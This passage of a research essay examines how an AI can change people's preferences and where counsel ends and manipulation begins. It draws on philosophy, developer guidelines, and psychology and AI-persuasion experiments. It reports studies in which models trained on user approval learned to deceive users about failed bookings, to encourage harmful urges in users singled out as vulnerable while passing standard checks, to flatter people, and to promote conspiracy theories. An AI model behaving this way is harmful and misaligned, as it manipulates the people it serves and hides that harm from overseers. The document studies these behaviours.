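However, the pattern doesn't prove manipulation. An honest doctor writing to Walter might send 17 out of 20 messages against the tonic because most of the evidence is against it. To tell the doctor from the company, the defender has to know what conclusion good reasoning would reach. That is feasible for a question about dates. But Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, pressed Christiano on moral and philosophical arguments, where a person and their AI may both be unable to detect a mistake.

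Wei Dai also worried about overprotection. If filters flagged anyone whose views changed unexpectedly, a person with a new moral idea might look like the victim of an attack. Moral progress would then depend on what changes the filters were built to expect. Christiano replied that an AI should examine a message's effects, not whether its sender seems to have changed. He acknowledged that nobody has defined the ideal process, which is probably something people do together.

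On Christiano's measure, the records bring Walter closer to what he would conclude with careful thought. The frightening stories do too, if we judge only his conclusion. The measure separates the two methods only if we also count departures from careful thought that lead to the right conclusion. A good reason to count them is that a man who has learned to believe whatever frightens him will be just as easy to move when the next story is false.

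### Rules for a relationship

Most of these tests examine a message or a single change of mind. *Constructive Alignment*, by Kanwal and Tran, instead treats alignment as a problem of control over time, in which designers regulate how an AI affects the development of people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran want that development to remain coherent, endorsed by people on reflection, based on good evidence and within limits on manipulation. They also want it to leave people more capable when the future is uncertain.

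The conditions can conflict because people's preferences have several layers. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and broad values. The hospital records would give Walter better evidence and further his goal of protecting patients, but they would also damage his idea of himself as the husband who saved his wife, so his preferences might become less coherent for a while. The limit on manipulation also needs a measure. A cap on how far or how quickly someone may change would be fairly easy to apply, but it could rule out the records and allow frightening stories, since one afternoon with the records could change Walter more than a month of the stories.

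Still, a designer who watched a whole course of influence could catch the steady reassurance that changed Alice.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects could negotiate and agree on. People already judge influence by the role of the person exerting it. For example, they expect a barrister to present one side of a case but would object if a judge did the same.

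An AI that edits health leaflets would have some duty to the patients who read them, so it should raise the records even if Walter would rather not hear about them. A companion app that he talks to about his marriage might reasonably leave the subject alone unless he asked or was about to refuse treatment himself. Neither role would permit wearing him down at night. This role-based approach may be the most practical of the proposals because it doesn't require a single definition for every setting, but it works best where people already know the role. No human job closely resembles an assistant that remembers ten years of someone's conversations and also talks to millions of other people. Widely used AI could also shift the norms for its own role, which is the slow change that Byrnes fears.

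### What developers tell their models

Philosophers don't agree on how to tell counsel from manipulation, so some companies that deploy AI have written their own rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets Claude change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reasoning. The constitution also offers the rule of thumb that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

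OpenAI's rules have changed on the question Walter raises. The first draft of its Model Spec, from May 2024, included a principle against trying to change anyone's mind. In its example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model is supposed to state the scientific consensus and then decline to argue. In 2025, OpenAI dropped that principle and instead forbade the model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis.

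Under the 2024 principle, the assistant could mention the surgery once but shouldn't press the point, no matter how many patients might read the leaflet. The 2025 rule and Anthropic's constitution both allow it to show Walter the records and answer his objections, but they count against the night-time campaign, which relies on selective emphasis and on his being easier to frighten when alone.

These rules use words such as "exploit" and "relevant" without defining them, so they depend on the model's judgement in each case. One commenter on Byrnes's essay thinks judgement is enough, because people can distinguish counsel from manipulation, and can tell an AI to avoid what they themselves would call manipulation and to report doubtful cases. Another objected that an AI with some further aim could look for methods that its user wouldn't recognise as manipulation, or keep the user from asking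 the question that would reveal those methods.

An AI finds it harder to manipulate people if it has to disclose its methods. An assistant could hardly tell Walter that it had waited until he was alone because he was easier to frighten then. But it might tell him, and even believe, that it had chosen a quiet moment to discuss something important.

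## Evidence on hindsight in people and on influence by AI systems

If Walter's assistant told him honestly how it had changed his mind, he would still have to decide whether he approved. He would rely on his memory of what he used to believe and his own explanation of why he stopped believing it. Psychologists have tested such memories and explanations, along with people's forecasts of how they will feel. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how AI systems affect people's beliefs and how people rate the systems that influence them.

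### Forecasts of feelings

The objection to serving current preferences assumes that people sometimes have good reasons to reject an earlier judgement. For example, they may have misjudged how an outcome would feel.

In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas how happy they would be in the years after their tenure decision. The professors expected to be much happier if they got tenure than if they didn't. But former colleagues who had failed to get tenure in the previous five years were about as happy as those who had succeeded. The forecasts and the outcomes came from different people, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

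Psychologists dispute how large people's errors are when they predict their own feelings. Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that many studies asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, but later asked only how they felt in general. When the two questions matched, the forecasts were much more accurate. Wilson and Gilbert replied that the error also appears in studies without this flaw.

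People are also slow to learn from bad forecasts. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010) questioned people before and after events such as a Super Bowl defeat and a presidential election. Afterwards, people misremembered their forecasts as closer to what they had actually felt. Reminding them of their real forecasts helped them to predict better next time. An assistant could record what Ruth expected from the copy of her father and show her the record a year later, which would probably improve her judgement in hindsight.

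These errors are a reason to doubt a current preference only if the preference depends on a prediction of how the person will feel. Derek wanted to be a poet even if poetry made him unhappy, so predicting his unhappiness more accurately might not have changed his mind.

### Remembered pain

People can also misjudge an experience when they remember it. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues asked 32 people to hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by one degree but remained unpleasant. Asked to choose which trial to repeat, 22 people chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

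The usual explanation is the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to how long it lasted. Suppose each 30 seconds in the coldest water causes 8 units of discomfort, and the warmer 30 seconds cause 5. Total discomfort is then 16 for the short trial and 21 for the long one, but the average of the worst part and the last part is 8 for the short trial and 6.5 for the long one.

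In a 2022 meta-analysis, Alaybek and colleagues found strong support for the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. But the average of how people felt at each moment predicted their later ratings about as well. Hindsight is therefore a reasonable guide to most experiences, and is most likely to mislead when someone can arrange the ending.

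Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) randomly assigned 682 colonoscopy patients to an ordinary procedure or to one in which the doctor left the instrument still for a short time at the end. This prolonged the procedure but made its last moments less painful. Afterwards, patients rated the longer procedure less unpleasant than the ordinary one, at 4.4 against 4.9 on a ten-point scale. They were also somewhat more likely to return for another colonoscopy over the following years, so the extra discomfort may have benefited some of them.

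This evidence supports the premise that later endorsement depends partly on what the AI has done, and extends it to changes in memory. The soothed Alice and the influenced Bob approved because their standards had changed, whereas the colonoscopy patients presumably disliked pain as much as ever and the doctor changed only what they remembered.

An AI can interfere with memory more directly. In an experiment reported by the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, 180 people read a news article. Some then read an AI-written summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot, and in half of these groups the AI added false details. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories of the article and the fewest correct ones. The misleading summary had no clear effect. Each group had only 36 people, and those with the misleading chatbot were also the least sure of their memories, which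 might make them more cautious. Still, if Alice looks back on her year by talking it over with the assistant that shaped it, she may endorse it because of things she falsely remembers.

### Defending a choice one never made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain their choice, but in some trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. People noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and the researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness". Some people explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

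The effect also occurs with tastes. In a later experiment, Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked supermarket shoppers to taste two jams, then gave them the other jam when they went to taste their favourite again. Even when bitter grapefruit replaced cinnamon and apple, shoppers noticed the switch no more than half the time. People do better with moral and political opinions. According to Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, they notice between a third and a half of reversals of their stated opinions at the time. Those who don't notice will often argue for the opposite of what they said.

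Some of these manufactured preferences last. Wu cites studies in which people later favoured faces they had originally rejected, and in which altering people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) found that some changed political attitudes were still present a week later.

A retrospective specification rewards an assistant for considered approval, and these people had considered the matter and given reasons. The experimenters got this approval just by controlling the record of what people had chosen. An assistant that stores a person's stated preferences and reads them back controls a similar record. The evidence also raises a problem for a prospective specification, since Alice may defend the new version if an assistant misreports her original instruction. But the designers could protect the original by keeping a copy that the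 assistant can't edit.

Wu also tested choice blindness in the kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and explained their choice. In four of the 20 trials, the page asking for an explanation instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

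Participants did not object to 91% of the swaps, but they probably noticed some of these. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, and some justifications matched the answer that the person had chosen. Participants also could no longer see the two answers side by side, and few people care deeply which of two chatbot answers is better. Wu replies that developers collect only the recorded label, so an unspoken objection does not correct it.

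The experiment shows how weakly people can hold the preferences they report. It doesn't show that 91% of training labels are wrong, because ordinary annotation involves no sleight of hand. When Wu reversed labels in a training set, the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved once about 16% of labels were reversed for a smaller reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Accuracy on the standard test barely reflected the early damage, falling by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels reversed. Reversing the closest 30% of comparisons did far more harm than reversing the clearest 30%. The kidney study found that people's answers are also least stable on close comparisons.

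Replacing human judges with AI doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu calmly told fifteen language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, with their earlier reasoning still in view, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but pressed it to change its mind, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

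### Training on the approval of simulated users

Choice blindness shows that other people can manufacture a person's endorsement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI trained for approval would learn to do the same with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those with the best and worst ratings.

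| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the failure | To say the booking had worked, or to put the user off travelling |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
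| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned it.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that 98% of users were independent-minded and rewarded sound advice, while 2% were easily led and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify the 2% from cues in their descriptions and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else good advice. A random check of 50 conversations would have a 36% chance of including none with the vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

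The remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harm in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, using another model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather.

When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning privately, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Training had rewarded the advice, and the kind motives stated in its reasoning did not prevent it. This bears on the hope that a well-meaning AI would restrain itself. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model meant well.

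The experiment is good evidence that an AI can win approval in ways that don't help the person. It is weaker evidence that an AI will change people's standards, because the therapy model mostly exploited urges that users already had, and its conversations were short. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no significant extra harm. The theoretical result that long horizons favour changing the person therefore remains untested in this setting.

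The researchers also decided in advance what their simulated users would reward. They argue that the results matter if even a few real users give such feedback, and they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

### How real users rate such conversations

Real users sometimes reward conversations of this kind. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, language models classified the conversations for three risks: that the AI would distort the user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements, or take over decisions that should express their values.

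Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. Human raters agreed with the classifier to within one level on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test of whether the classifier separates moderate cases from severe ones.

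In fewer conversations, harm seemed to have already happened. In 0.048%, users had apparently come to hold distorted beliefs. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had affirmed, and most still believed them. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these users regretted it immediately, and some said the message hadn't sounded like them.

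Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down:

| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up, compared with average |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Higher |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | Higher |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | Much lower |

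The last row gives some support for relying on hindsight. A user who sends a drafted message and then sees a relationship suffer has learned something that the draft alone didn't show. But the classifier counted expressions of regret as signs of this harm, so it partly selected for conversations that users would rate low. Users with distorted beliefs had no similar warning, because they judged the conversation by the beliefs it had given them. Hindsight simulation has a similar limit, since it can show buyers that a purchase was bad but can't show them that their own judgement has changed.

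These observational findings don't show that the risky parts of a conversation caused the high ratings. Users chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so the data would not include regret that a user felt a month later but never mentioned.

Training may not transfer the preferences in these ratings directly to a model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The rate of harmful answers neither rose nor fell much when there were more replies to pick from, although users' ratings might suggest it would rise.

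### Flattery after a quarrel

Experiments can show more clearly how flattery affects a person's judgement. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with about 1,600 people in total. Participants considered a hypothetical quarrel in one experiment and discussed a real one from their own lives in the other. In both, they received either flattering or less flattering responses from an AI.

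In an experiment with hypothetical quarrels, flattering AI responses raised people's belief that they were in the right by about 2.1 points on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 1.4. With real quarrels, the effects were smaller, at 1.0 and 0.5 points. In the hypothetical experiment, people also rated the quality of the flattering responses about 0.6 points higher, were more willing to return to the AI, and trusted it more on moral questions.

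The study measured intentions straight after a short exchange, so it doesn't show whether people went on to lose friends or would have thanked the AI a year later. But it does show that the AI's agreement both raised people's approval and changed the judgement behind it. Someone who has just become more certain of being right will naturally think well of an adviser who said so. If developers trained an AI on such ratings, they would reward it for influencing users in a way that the other person in the quarrel had no chance to dispute.

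### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Influence by an AI can also benefit people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI turned the description into a one-sentence claim, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then exchanged three rounds of messages with the language model GPT-4 Turbo over about eight minutes. For one group, the researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory. A control group talked to it about an unrelated topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

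In the first of two main experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed its theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Researchers questioned the first group again after ten days and two months, and found no significant return towards the old belief. Belief in theories that nobody had discussed also fell, but by much less.

In 2026, *Science* issued an expression of concern about errors in the published analysis. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and still show a fall of about 20% that lasted two months. The point estimates above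 come from the original paper.

Other experiments make it unlikely that the effect came from those errors. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments. A separate group, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion about health conspiracies in *Chatbots Reduce Health-Related Conspiracy Beliefs*, an experiment with 554 people. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the method also works when people think they are talking to a human. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports a smaller fall in belief, about seven points among 1,514 adults, for theories about events only days old.

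The average does not show how many people kept their belief. In the first experiment, only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, made this point in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* and argued that the needs behind such beliefs remain.

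The method looks like counsel by most of the proposed tests. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. When people named a conspiracy that really happened, their belief did not significantly fall, though there were too few such cases to be sure. However, the AI was instructed to persuade, so it would fail a test that required an adviser to be indifferent to what the listener concludes.

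It is harder to say whether the participants would have wanted this beforehand. They had agreed to take part in a study and told the researchers how strongly they believed the theory and how much it mattered to them, but none of this shows whether they wanted to lose the belief. The effect was weaker among those who cared more about the theory. But even among those who called it most important to their view of the world, belief fell by about six points more than in the control group. Some of them might have refused the conversation if they had known how it would end. But most people also want their beliefs to be true, so a prospective specification that corrects factual errors could still support the dialogue.

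It is less clear that such a specification covers changes in what people value. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 adults. The dialogues reduced belief in the theories, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to see them more favourably. Few would regret that change, but it shows that an AI meant only to correct facts can also alter attitudes, as Byrnes warned when he objected to separating the two.

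A later experiment tested whether the same method works for falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People who saw the AI argue for a theory rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative than people who saw it argue against one. They also reported more trust in AI.

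This is direct evidence against treating approval as a sign of good influence. A developer who kept the higher-rated chatbot would have kept the misleading one. More encouragingly, later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and instructing the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at spreading such beliefs. One recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. But someone has to supply the corrections, and the other two results depend on rules about what an AI may say, which developers have to set without waiting for users' approval.

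People may not be able to tell which kind of influence they have received by asking themselves what persuaded them. *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* (Carnegie Mellon University) mentions research in which participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational use of evidence. They may be right, since the AI did rely on evidence. But people in the choice blindness experiments also gave sensible reasons for choices they had never made.

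### What the experiments did not ask

None of these experiments tested whether people still endorse a change in what they value after learning exactly how an AI caused it. Such an experiment would be the most useful test of whether endorsement can distinguish counsel from manipulation once a person knows the method.

Two results come close. In the conspiracy experiment, people gave up their new belief after they were told it was false. But that tests whether people will drop an error, and many of the hard cases involve no false belief. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had reason to think a model was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the conversation. The differences were modest (0.31 and 0.20 standard deviations). These people also learned about the bias before the model could persuade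 them, whereas Alice would learn about her assistant's methods after a year of contentment.

A direct test could use a harmless preference, such as a taste for jazz. Researchers would first ask people whether they wanted to acquire the taste and which methods they would accept. They would then assign some people to guided listening and others to a feed that exploited their habits. Afterwards, they would ask both groups whether they were glad of the result, then explain the method and ask again.

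Suppose 80% of each group approved at first. If, after learning how the AI had changed them, 80% of the guided-listening group still approved but only 30% of the feed group did, informed endorsement would distinguish the two kinds of influence where plain endorsement had not, and an AI could reasonably aim for it. If approval stayed at 80% in both groups, telling people how an AI had changed them would not be enough to protect them.

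Even a clear result would not cover the slowest kinds of influence. The conspiracy experiment followed people for two months, while Alice's assistant had a year to influence her.
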